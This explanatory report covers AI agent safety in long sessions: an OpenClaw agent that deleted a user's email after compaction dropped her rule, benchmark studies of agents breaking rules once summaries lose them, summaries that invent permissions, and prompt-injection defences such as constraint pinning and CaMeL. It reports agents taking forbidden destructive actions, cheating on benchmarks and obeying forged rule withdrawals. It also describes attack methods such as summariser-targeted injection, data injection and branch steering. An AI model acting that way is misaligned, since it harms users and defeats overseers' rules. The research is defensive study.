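A long inbox and an automatic summary were enough to cause the incident, without any prompt injection. Hostile email came up only later, when readers warned Yue that a message in her inbox could contain an injection, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*.

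### What others added

Later accounts disagree about the damage. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, wrote that the agent deleted the entire inbox. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that it "attempted to delete" emails. In an exchange quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent later wrote that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails.

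In that exchange, Yue asked whether the agent remembered her instruction, and it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Yue's question had just restated the rule, so this answer is poor evidence against the explanation that compaction had removed it before the deletions. The agent may still have had the rule in some form and broken it anyway. The summary would show whether the rule survived, but none of these accounts reproduces it.

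The explanation fits how OpenClaw works. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, the harness summarises older turns and keeps recent messages intact. An instruction from the start of a session therefore gets summarised, while the latest batch of emails is kept in full. Commenters told Yue she should have put the rule in the agent's memory file, which survives compaction. They also said OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop" message. Yue's messages contained other words, which may be why they didn't work.

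### Recreating the inbox

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b the same kind of task, which was to suggest deletions but not act on them. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, and a scripted message told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted email after compaction in 30 of them.

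The summary kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted email in 28 of the 75 sessions without the rule (37%) and 2 of the 25 with it (8%). The sessions combined 20 random seeds with five follow-up messages, so they aren't fully independent, but the gap is large.

Restating the rule in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Deletions probably continued partly because a summary can change the task as well as drop the rule. In the session that Wang and colleagues show in detail, the summary turned a request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional and spam email.

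### Nine tasks and seven models

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured the effect of compaction more systematically in June, with a benchmark called ConstraintRot. Each scenario has a rule near the start, then harmless tasks that lengthen the conversation, and finally a request that would normally lead the agent to break the rule. The request includes all the data the agent needs, so a refusal can't be due to missing information. A program then checks the agent's tool call, for example to see whether an email's recipient is outside the company.

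The table lists the nine rules and how much more often agents broke each one after compaction. The first five are arbitrary company rules, and the last four are safety norms that models often follow without being told.

| Rule | Kind | Increase in violations (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| No email to outside recipients | Company rule | 62 |
| Emails in English only | Company rule | 67 |
| No status reports by email | Company rule | 43 |
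| No database operations outside one region | Company rule | 33 |
| No purchases above $100 | Company rule | 43 |
| No deleting production data | Safety norm | 14 |
| No reading secret login keys | Safety norm | 10 |
| No disclosing a customer's social security number | Safety norm | 0 |
| No switching off audit logs | Safety norm | 0 |

Seven models attempted every task three times under each of seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes. The first condition had no rule, the second had the rule in the full conversation, and the third used a version of that conversation compacted by the harness. Two more conditions added hostile content intended to remove the rule from the summary. The last two tested Chen's defence, one with hostile content and one without.

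Chen defines the decay caused by compaction as

$$\text{decay} = P(\text{violation} \mid C(H), r) - P(\text{violation} \mid H, r)$$

$H$ is the conversation before the final request, including the rule, $r$ is that request, and $C(H)$ is the compacted version of $H$. Each $P$ is the probability that the agent breaks the rule given the context shown after the bar. Both terms use the same model and request, so the difference is the effect of compaction. For example, Kimi-K2.5 broke the rule in 59% of runs with the compacted conversation and 0% with the full one, so its decay is 59 percentage points.

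### From 0% to 30%

| Model | No rule given | Rule in full conversation | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

No model broke a rule when it had the full conversation, but after compaction the models broke rules in 30% of runs. In a larger experiment with five of the models and six repetitions per task, compaction raised the violation rate by 37 percentage points (95% confidence interval 31 to 43).

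DeepSeek and Kimi violated the rules more often after compaction than when they had never been given the rules. Chen suggests that the summary makes the pending task look normal while leaving out the rule. This is plausible, but each percentage in the table comes from only 27 runs. DeepSeek violated the rules in 16 runs after compaction and in 10 runs without the rules, a difference that could be chance.

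Whether the agent followed the rule depended on whether the summary kept it. A separate model checked the summaries for the rule in the 405 compacted runs of five models, including runs with hostile content. The agent broke the rule in 38% of the 315 runs where the summary had dropped it and in none of the 90 where the summary had kept it. The checking was imperfect, but a simple keyword search covering all seven models gave nearly the same rates, 43% and 1%.

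Violations of the company rules rose by 50 points on average, compared with 6 for the safety norms. Models usually refuse to disclose a social security number even without being told to, so losing that rule changes little. The smaller rise therefore doesn't show that summaries preserve safety norms better. A model's training doesn't cover a particular company's rule against sending status reports by email. The employee's rule against outside email in the freezer example is similarly vulnerable, because emailing a supplier is normally helpful.

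The rule's position in the context also matters. Chen gave three models the same company rules through different channels. Compaction raised violations by 50 points when the rule was a user's instruction, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it came from a tool result. Violations did not increase when the rule was in a system message that the harness preserved.

A delegation message usually enters a subagent's context as ordinary conversation. If the subagent then reads enough to trigger compaction of its own context, as can happen in Claude Code, a rule in that message can be lost the same way Yue's instruction was. The parent can also lose the rule before it delegates, in which case its subagents never receive it. Chen tested only single agents, so the size of these effects is unknown.

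### Deletion, not length

Compaction happens in long conversations, where a model can also follow rules less reliably even though they are still in its context. Chen separated the two effects using GLM-5.1. The model never broke the rule when it was visible in an uncompressed conversation of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60% of the time when it was given a summary from which Chen had removed the rule, and never after Chen put the rule back into the same summary. This is strong evidence that the missing rule caused the violations. However, 5,900 tokens is short by current standards, so the test can't exclude the possibility that models follow visible rules less reliably in much longer conversations.

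Chen also tested whether the model that writes the summary matters more than the model that acts on it. Chen had three models write summaries and gave each summary to each model, using the five company rules. The table shows how often the acting model broke the rule, with 15 runs per combination.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
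| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM had looked like the safest agent in the main test, but it broke the rule in more than half of the runs when it acted on DeepSeek's summaries. Its apparent caution came from writing summaries that kept the rule. Chen concludes that violations depend on the summariser and not the agent, which slightly overstates the result. The average violation rate ranged from 9% to 60% across summarisers and from 29% to 55% across agents. Claude also broke the rule much less often than DeepSeek when both acted on DeepSeek's summaries.

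This can be a problem for operators who use a cheaper model to write the summaries. They may have tested the main model carefully, but they rely on the cheaper one to preserve their rules.

### How often ordinary summaries lose rules

Chen used very short summaries, which probably raises the headline figure. With a 300-word limit, 88% of rules survived and agents broke the rules in 7% of runs. With a 15-word limit, 23% survived and agents broke the rules in 28% of runs. A real coding agent would rarely compress hours of work into 15 words.

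Existing frameworks can also lead to violations. With DeepSeek as the agent, the violation rate rose from 0% to 65% in LangGraph with a summarising step, and reached 95% with LangMem's standard summariser. It reached 100% with an AutoGen component that keeps only recent messages, because the oldest ones are always removed. Each figure comes from 20 runs. In Chen's own harness, a method that kept the oldest turn as well as the recent ones caused no violations, but only because the rule was in the oldest turn. According to Tom's Hardware, Yue gave her instruction partway through other work, so this method might not have preserved it.

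*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied much longer tasks with stronger models. In one benchmark, agents rebuild a piece of software and must follow three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. The rules appear only in the first user message. On average, the first summary was missing 0.9 of the three rules, the tenth 1.9 and the thirtieth 2.7. Each summary is written from the previous one, so a lost rule does not come back.

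On average, Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.5 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.8 and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7, even though the harness explicitly prompted them for constraints that should persist. The agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, so these runs don't show that losing the rules caused the cheating.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had stated 269 requirements before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The likely reason is that a model writing a summary includes what it needs to continue, and it can continue without a prohibition, though not correctly. The agent can also recover information about what to build from the files it has written, whereas an instruction not to touch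 something may exist nowhere else.

For the same reason, task scores are a poor way to detect lost rules. The two models with the largest context windows scored about the same whether the harness compacted their work often or rarely, so an operator watching only those scores would not have noticed a problem.

Wang and colleagues found much heavier losses, with an average of 17% of rules surviving. In their main tests, they placed one unrelated rule at the top of a 100,000-token history, usually stitched together from several conversations, and mostly used small open models as summarisers. This is a harder test than a session in which the user's instructions concern the work at hand. But even with 126 real constraints taken from software issue reports, no summariser they tested kept more than 29%. Stressing a rule's importance or repeating it helped somewhat, but neither reliably preserved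 it.

### Summaries that invent permissions

A summary can also contain a rule or an approval that nobody gave. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) compared agents' summaries with a record of what the agents were allowed to do. In one case, a manager approved a renaming and withdrew the approval two steps later, but the summary still treated it as approved. The agent that continued from this summary went ahead with the renaming in two of four runs. When Chu replaced the false sentence with neutral text, the agent did not go ahead with the renaming in any run.

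Such errors were rare in the two small models tested on new tasks. False permissions appeared in 0.1% and 1.3% of summaries, and invented restrictions in 1.2% and 2.4%. These are probably undercounts, because the AI readers that confirmed the errors saw only summaries that a program had already flagged. Across two sets of replays, removing the false permissions reduced the number of runs with unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 of 120, though Chu decided to pool the sets after seeing the data. In a later set, the number fell only from 17 to 11 of 48 runs.

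A summary that wrongly records permission may be worse than one that omits a rule. An agent that has lost a rule might still ask before doing something drastic, but it has little reason to ask if its own notes record that the manager has agreed. Restoring a rule that requires approval may not help either, because the summary records that approval was given.

### Untrusted content that biases the summary

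The summarising model reads the whole conversation, including any web pages and tool results, so an attacker who wrote some of that material can influence what the summary leaves out. The attacker only needs the summary to omit an existing rule, and then someone to request what that rule prohibited. In most prompt injections, the attacker instead tries to get the agent to follow a new instruction.

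Chen tested two fixed forms of this attack. One adds a large amount of ordinary-looking material that competes with the rule for space, and the other adds text urging the summariser to omit the rule. On average, agents broke the rule in 26% of runs with the first and 28% with the second, slightly less than the 30% under compaction with no attack.

The averages hide large differences between models. Text aimed at the summariser raised GLM-5.1's violations from 0% to 22%, and bulk material raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 4% to 19%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's violations fell from 19% to 0% under both attacks. Perhaps the suspicious text made it more careful, but Chen didn't test this.

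Chen then tried several versions of the attack on three models with the five company rules, and reported the most successful version for each.

| Model | Long hostile document without an instruction to the summariser | Most successful version |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85% | 100% |
| GLM-5.1 | 40% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 65% |

For Claude, Chen emphasises a rise from 0% to 65%, but the 0% comes from an earlier version of the attack that had failed. Compared with the long document alone, the rise is 25 points. Choosing the best of several versions after seeing the results also makes the attack look somewhat more effective than it is. Still, a model that resists one version can be vulnerable to another, and an attacker can keep trying new ones.

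Marking outside text as untrusted, a common defence against injection, did not help. Agents with this defence broke the rules in 43% of runs without an attack and 45% with one, about the same as agents with no defence. The marking affects how the model treats text in its context, but it can't restore a rule removed by summarisation.

### Keeping rules out of the summary

Chen's remedy, *constraint pinning*, has the harness copy the rules into a separate store that compaction never touches. After each compaction, the harness inserts the rules into the new context word for word and checks that the context still contains them. With pinning, none of the seven models broke a rule in the main test, with or without the fixed attacks.

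The pinned rule took up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token conversation. Pinning the rule didn't make the agents overcautious. In a test of permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague or buying something under the spending limit, agents with pinned rules completed 99%, compared with 90% when the rule was in the full conversation.

Pinning requires the harness to identify which sentences are rules. This is easy for a written policy but harder for a remark in a chat, and Chen notes that the method doesn't cover rules that nobody has stated explicitly. In a test by Wang and colleagues, a small model read each user message as it arrived and added any lasting instruction to a list, which the harness appended to every summary. The list captured 90% to 95% of the rules, and agents made the compliant choice in 93% to 96% of test questions, up from about 54%.

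The extractor reads only the user's messages, which is also sensible for security because text from a web page can't be recorded as a rule. In a subagent, however, the "user" is the parent agent. If an injection has already shaped the delegation message, the extractor could preserve the attacker's instruction through every later compaction. The list also needs a way to remove rules the user has withdrawn.

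Santos-Grueiro (2026) independently developed a similar defence, SafeContext, published in May in *Ghost in the Context*. SafeContext identifies rules before the harness shortens the conversation, reserves space for them and can repeat them near the latest request when space runs short. It also checks that a rule still applies to the right person, object and condition, because a summary can keep a rule's wording but attach it to the wrong thing.

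SafeContext's gains were small. It raised the share of answers that respected every applicable rule from about 3%, when old text was cut off, to between 6% and 7%. On average, it performed about the same as a well-structured summary. The test was extreme, because Santos-Grueiro used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and allowed them only 260 tokens of context. Pinning solved the problem in Chen's experiment because the models always obeyed a rule they could see, but it can do much less for a model that often ignores visible rules.

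Pinning can also fail with capable models. Agents broke pinned rules in 17% of runs when a fake operator message withdrawing the rules appeared in the recent, unsummarised part of the conversation. Labelling the rules as the operator's and not open to change by anything in the conversation reduced this to 10%. Pinning worked better when the false claim that a rule no longer applied was in a tool result that the harness then summarised, with violations in 2% of runs. It also worked when the relevant rule was stored among 15 others.

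Chen argues that no wording can fully solve this, because a model that receives everything as text can't reliably tell an operator's real update from a forged one. Real changes to the rules would have to reach the harness through a separate channel that nothing in the conversation can write to.

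## Reading untrusted content without the power to act: the dual-model pattern and CaMeL

Pinning keeps a rule in an agent's context, but doesn't guarantee that the agent will obey it. Another approach assumes that models will sometimes follow injected instructions, and gives no tools to the model that reads untrusted content. A subagent without tools can't send email or delete files, even if a supplier's page contains instructions to do so. Delegating the reading to this subagent protects the system, provided that the subagent's output can't steer an agent that does have tools.

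Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) is an influential design of this kind. In later tests, injected instructions almost never succeeded against it, but agents using it completed far fewer tasks.

### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into two language models. The *privileged model* takes the user's requests and can use tools, but never reads untrusted content. The *quarantined model* reads untrusted content but has no tools. Willison assumes that an injection may take over the quarantined model at any moment.

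Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes material between the two models. Suppose a user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email and store it as a variable, then asks for a summary of that variable. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as a second variable. The privileged model then tells the controller to display the second variable. The privileged model handles only the variables' names, so an instruction in the email never reaches it.

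The quarantined model is in effect a subagent whose report the parent agent never reads. In the freezer example, by contrast, the reports went straight into the context of the agent with the email account. Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is on the list before showing it to the privileged model.

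*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) states the general principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must have no way to trigger a consequential action. In one of the paper's six patterns, the parent agent sends a separate, isolated model to each document, and software checks the form of each answer before anything else uses it. In the freezer example, each subagent would return only a number of years, and a program would pick the largest. A supplier could still lie about its own warranty, but it couldn't change the other four numbers or pass an instruction to the parent.

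Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. An attacker can also use the text that the controller displays to deceive the user, for instance by asking them to paste private information into a website.

### The wrong address in the meeting notes

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), the paper that introduced CaMeL, describes another weakness of the dual-model pattern. Willison (2025) explains it using the paper's example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes. The privileged model can plan this without reading the notes.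 But someone who has tampered with the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address, and the assistant will send the document there even though every step of the plan is correct.

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", therefore also tracks where each value came from. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of the Python language. For Bob's document, a simplified version might look like this:

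```
notes    = find_meeting_notes()
address  = quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", notes, type=EmailAddress)
title    = quarantined_model("Which document did Bob want?", notes, type=Text)
document = fetch_file(title)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the notes and gives them to the quarantined model, which must return an answer of the type the program specifies. For the address, the answer must be in the form of an email address.

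The interpreter also attaches labels called capabilities to every value. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, these record the value's sources and who may read it. If the interpreter computes a value $y$ from $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the natural rule for combining the sources $S$ and permitted readers $R$ is

$$S(y) = S(x_1) \cup \dots \cup S(x_n), \qquad R(y) = R(x_1) \cap \dots \cap R(x_n)$$

So $y$ inherits every source of its inputs, and only people allowed to read every input may read $y$. The address in the example still has the meeting notes as a source, even though it looks like any other address.

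Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy against these labels. An email policy might require that the recipient is already allowed to read the attachment. If the document is shared with Bob and the notes contain his real address, the email goes out. If an attacker has replaced the address, the check fails, and the system can block the email or ask the user. The attacker could also change the document's title. Bob would then receive the wrong document, but only one he was already allowed to read.

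The two models don't have to be equally capable. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so a small model can do the quarantined work. If it runs on the user's own computer, the company that provides the planning model never sees the user's notes. A small model may be easier to fool, but it still can't add a step to the program.

### What CaMeL costs on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test such defences on AgentDojo, the benchmark behind several of the results above. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attack cases, and later versions have more than 900. The agent works with simulated email, files, bank accounts, travel bookings and team chat, and the injections appear where a stranger's text would, such as in the body of an email. A program then inspects the simulation to see, for example, whether money has moved (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, *Assessing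 Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, 2026), so the score doesn't depend on another model's judgement.

CaMeL's developers wrote that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo, but that benchmark uses fixed attacks, and a real attacker can adapt. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to revise each injection over six rounds, based only on which versions had worked. It tested ten defences on the banking, travel and team-chat tasks. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4o-mini.

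| Defence | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Revised attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 52% | 67% |
| DataFilter | 13% | 33% | 65% |
| ProtectAI | 7% | 15% | 47% |
| DRIFT | 3% | 6% | 49% |
| Progent | 8% | 8% | 63% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 26% |

DataFilter and ProtectAI screen what the agent reads, while Progent checks each tool call against a policy derived from the user's request. DRIFT is the planning defence described earlier. Revising the attacks helped most against the two filters, which have to recognise an injection to stop it. CaMeL doesn't need to recognise injections, so disguising them better helps the attacker little.

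Across all five models in the main tests, at most 1.8% of attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but the agents completed only 26% to 53% of harmless tasks. The completion rate depended heavily on the planning model, with GPT-5.4-mini completing twice as many tasks as GPT-4o-mini.

The tradeoff looks worse for a model that already resists injections well. With Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeL cut the success rate of the revised attacks from 1.8% to 0.5%, but it also cut the share of harmless tasks completed from 70% to 40%. However, attacks revised over six rounds are fairly modest, and CaMeL is also meant to stop attacks that nobody has tried yet. An operator whose agent can move money may accept the lower completion rate, but it's hard to justify for a low-risk assistant.

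CaMeL also takes more time and preparation. *ToolFence* (2026) found it significantly slower than defences that filter text or adjust the prompt, because its programs are longer than ordinary tool requests. Developers have to describe the format of every tool's output in advance, because CaMeL's planning model writes code to handle results it never sees. An ordinary agent can work out the format from the result itself.

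### Delegation between CaMeL agents

Even if every agent has its own copy of CaMeL, untrusted text can still reach the next agent inside a delegation message, as it did in the job-applicant demonstration. Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom helped develop CaMeL, propose a fix called multi-CaMeL.

It splits each delegation message into an instruction and a set of named values. The subagent's planning model reads the instruction but never the contents of the values, which the subagent's program retrieves only when it runs. In the demonstration, the instruction would tell the notification agent to send the supplied text to Julie, and named values would hold the applicants' data. The interpreter rejects any message whose instruction depends on a tool's output, so the separation doesn't depend on the parent agent writing the message carefully. The values keep their labels when they pass between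 agents, so a policy in the subagent can take account of a web page that only the parent's other subagent has opened.

On the multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate over five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. On 112 tasks about industrial equipment, in which a main agent delegates to four subagents, CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL, which also protects the delegation messages, lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average and by less than one point for those two models.

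The guarantee depends on correct tracking, and CaMeL's interpreter has a known gap in tracking indirect influence. For example, if a program changes a setting only when a web page contains a certain word, the setting reveals something about the page even though nothing was copied from it. The interpreter can still leave that setting labelled as trusted. Multi-CaMeL builds on the same interpreter and has the same gap.

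How the tools are divided among agents may also affect how useful the system is. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) analysed systems that track labels in this way and found that they lose more usefulness as tasks need more tool calls. Assigning sensitive tools to specific agents reduced the loss. This is a reason to try the arrangement, but the analysis used abstract models of tasks and agents and ran no language models, so the size of the benefit in practice is unknown.

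### A correct plan with a corrupted value

Even when the plan is kept separate from the data, an agent can still act on false data. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that contain no instructions. The attacker writes text in a field open to anyone, such as the body of an email, and formats it so that a model mistakes part of it for trusted information, such as the sender's name. The agent then does what the user wanted, but with the attacker's data.

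The team added 108 such attacks to AgentDojo and ran them on GPT-5.2. Without a defence, ordinary injected instructions succeeded in 0.2% of cases, but the data attacks succeeded in 49.1%. Using CaMeL's two models without any policies reduced the data attacks' success rate to 25.0%. The quarantined model still extracted wrong values, and the program used them.

Under CaMeL's normal policies, 23.1% of the attacks still succeeded, although tracking the origin of data is supposed to catch them. Choi and colleagues traced this to a bug, which they reported to the developers, that made values lose their untrusted label when the quarantined model extracted them. In CaMeL's strict mode, which also tracks indirect influence, none of the attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 36.5% of harmless tasks, compared with 86.5% without a defence. The team had extended the policies to cover the final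 answer to the user as well as tool calls, which may account for some of the loss. With Progent, 22.2% of the attacks succeeded, but the agent completed 81.4% of the harmless tasks.

This is good evidence that origin tracking can stop corrupted values, and also that current versions do so by blocking much of the agent's normal work. Restricting answers to narrow types is a less disruptive but partial remedy, because an attacker who controls a yes-or-no answer can do less than one who controls a paragraph. *SPA* (2026) requires the quarantined model to answer in a format that the planner has fixed. Some formats include a way to signal failure, so the model needn't invent an answer when the text doesn't contain one. However, a false warranty length can still fit the required format.

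### Who writes the policies

Someone has to decide which recipients are trusted and which data may leave the company. The CaMeL paper acknowledges this burden and states plainly that prompt injection is not solved. Overly strict policies also bring back the constant approval requests that users learn to approve without reading. Willison considers CaMeL the first credible defence that doesn't rely on adding more AI, but he is "deeply nervous" about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

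One reply is that most users shouldn't have to write rules themselves. Willison hopes for well-chosen defaults, and a company could write rules once for the few tools that send data out or change something important. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues would instead build agents for narrow purposes, because they doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models. A narrow agent, such as a booking assistant, also needs far fewer rules than a general-purpose one.

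Automation has helped less so far. Choi and colleagues know of no practical method for automatically writing detailed policies with high accuracy. *CaMeLoT* adds checks on the program before it runs, which could catch a forbidden step before the agent has partly completed the task, but someone still has to specify what is forbidden. *APPA* (2026), which also tracks data flow, reports no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs and task completion rates between 64.2% and 91%. These results apply to the policies its developers chose and come from different benchmarks, so they don't show that APPA would beat CaMeL on AgentDojo.

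Evaluations of CaMeL often avoid the problem by leaving out policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues left them out partly because any particular set would have been arbitrary. Their results therefore show how well CaMeL protects the plan but provide little evidence about what happens to the data.

### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

Some requests depend on instructions in untrusted content. For example, an AgentDojo user might tell the agent to do everything on a to-do list at a certain web address. CaMeL's planning model can't read the list, so it can't write a program for the items on it. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of the tasks lost under CaMeL failed because the agent committed to a plan before seeing any results. In several other cases, a subagent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones instead, and the parent's program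 continued without adjusting for the substitution.

Part of this loss is hard to avoid, because these requests are also the most dangerous. In the AutoDojo experiments, fixed attacks on an undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to the content, and 43.3% of the time when the request specified everything. If a user tells an agent to follow a web page's instructions, there is no clear way to distinguish the instructions the user wanted from the ones an attacker added.

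Other tasks are unpredictable only in their details, and a longer plan can help with those. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planning model writes a program with branches for situations that may arise, such as a cookie notice covering the page. These programs average 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches on AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop tasks.

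Those branches also give an attacker more ways to misdirect the agent, which Foerster and colleagues call *branch steering*. In one example, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice, so the agent follows its branch for closing such notices and ends up on the attacker's website. The attacker makes the agent take the wrong branch without adding any steps to the program. Policies help little because a click, unlike an email, has no recipient or attachment to check. The team tested cross-checks between the screenshot, the page's code and a second model, but also built attacks designed to get past them.

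Web research is a hard case for CaMeL because a research subagent chooses each search after reading the last result. A looser version of the dual-model pattern could still work. The subagent would search and read freely, but it would have no access to private files or email and could return only typed values, such as a warranty length, to the parent's program. An injection could still falsify those values. It could also leak the delegation message through web requests, so the parent would have to keep private information out of that message.

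## What a Claude Code subagent inherits: instructions, tools, permissions and hooks

CaMeL changes how an agent plans its work, but most developers use an ordinary harness, where protection depends on what a subagent receives when it starts. Anthropic documents this in detail for Claude Code. By default, a Claude Code subagent inherits most of its parent's tools but only some of the parent's instructions.

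These details change often. Unless another date is given, the rules below come from Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* as of November 2026, when the newest Claude Code version it mentioned was 2.1.314.

### What a subagent knows when it starts

A developer defines a custom subagent in a text file with settings at the top and a system prompt below. When Claude starts the subagent, the harness gives it this prompt instead of Claude Code's main system prompt, along with a few facts such as the working directory. The subagent also gets the delegation message and, usually, the CLAUDE.md files, where users and organisations write lasting instructions.

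The subagent does not get the earlier conversation, the files its parent has read or the notes Claude has saved about the user's preferences. The table compares it with a fork and with two built-in subagents, Explore, which searches code, and Plan, which gathers background for a plan.

| Material | Ordinary subagent | Explore and Plan | Fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Its own | Its own | The parent's |
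| Earlier conversation | No | No | Yes |
| CLAUDE.md files | Yes, unless its definition omits them | No | Yes |
| Tools | From its definition, or inherited with some removed | Read-only | The parent's |
| Injected text the parent has read | Only if the delegation message repeats it | Only if the delegation message repeats it | Yes |

The built-in Explore and Plan subagents skip the CLAUDE.md files to save time and money. Since version 2.1.271, a developer can make a custom subagent do the same with the `omitClaudeMd` setting. Policy files installed by an organisation's administrators still load, unless the administrators wrote the subagent's definition. A subfolder's own CLAUDE.md also loads if the subagent opens files in that subfolder.

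Anthropic argues that most rules don't need to reach the subagent, because the parent agent still has them when it reads the result. This works for rules about how to write up findings, but a subagent may already have broken a rule about what it may do by the time the parent agent reads its report. Anthropic advises users to restate any rule that must reach the subagent when they ask Claude to delegate.

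Even then, Claude may leave the rule out of the delegation message. The employee who gave the email rule an hour ago could more safely put it in a CLAUDE.md file, which reaches ordinary subagents but not Explore or Plan, or in the subagent's own system prompt. When a script runs Claude Code without a user present, an option added in version 2.1.205 appends text to the system prompt of every subagent at every level, except forks, which reuse their parent's prompt.

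All of these deliver instructions as text, which the model can still disobey. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md files as "context, not enforced configuration" and recommends using a hook to block any action that must never happen.

### Subagents that work for a long time or come back

Each subagent compacts its own context when it fills up, independently of the main conversation. In Anthropic's sample log, a subagent had used 167,189 tokens before compaction. A research subagent reading freezer manuals could reach that point and lose a rule that was only in the delegation message. A rule in the system prompt is probably safer, as it was in Chen's tests.

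Since version 2.1.296, a developer can make a subagent compact its context earlier, at any threshold of 100,000 tokens or more. This keeps the context small, but each extra summary could omit a rule.

Claude can also resume a finished subagent, which then continues with its full history, including everything it read. If one of the supplier pages contained an injection, it is still in the subagent's history when Claude sends a second task. A new subagent would start without it. Claude cannot resume Explore and Plan, so they always start with a new history.

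An optional memory setting lets a subagent keep notes between sessions. Each time the subagent runs, the harness adds the start of these notes, up to 200 lines or 25 KB, to its system prompt. The harness also enables the file read, write and edit tools so that the subagent can maintain the notes. Memory is useful for a code reviewer that learns a project's conventions. For a subagent that reads untrusted web pages, the risk outweighs the benefit, because a note influenced by one page could return as part of the system prompt weeks later.

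### Tools

If a definition has no tool list, the subagent inherits the main conversation's tools, except a few that the harness always removes, such as the one for asking the user a question. Subagents normally run in the background, where the harness limits built-in tools to a fixed set that includes running commands, editing files and fetching web pages. Background subagents also keep every tool from services connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside software. If the employee connected the mailbox this way, each freezer researcher can try to send email.

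A developer can narrow this with an allowlist, a denylist or both. A tool on both lists is unavailable.

Command-line access needs particular care because commands can change files. Anthropic gives the example of a "safe-researcher" subagent that can read files, search them and run commands, and writes that it cannot edit or write files. It lacks the file-editing tools, but it can still change files through commands unless the permission check on each command stops it. Its tool list therefore restricts it less than its name suggests.

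Claude Code ignores any setting it doesn't recognise and reports no error, so a misspelled allowlist field leaves the subagent with every tool it would otherwise inherit. Since version 2.1.296, Claude Code has recorded unrecognised fields in a debug log, but a developer has to look for them there. A mistake inside the list is less dangerous, because Claude Code usually refuses to start the subagent if none of the listed tools exists.

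Deny rules in the settings apply to the main conversation and all its subagents. They can also block a single command, whereas listing one command in a subagent's denylist removes the subagent's access to the whole command line. Anthropic stresses that the harness enforces permission rules, while instructions affect only what Claude tries to do.

Subagent definitions in a project override a user's personal definitions with the same name, and definitions installed by an organisation's administrators override both. Someone who relies on a carefully restricted personal research subagent should therefore check whether an unfamiliar project defines a subagent with the same name.

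### When the parent's permission mode wins

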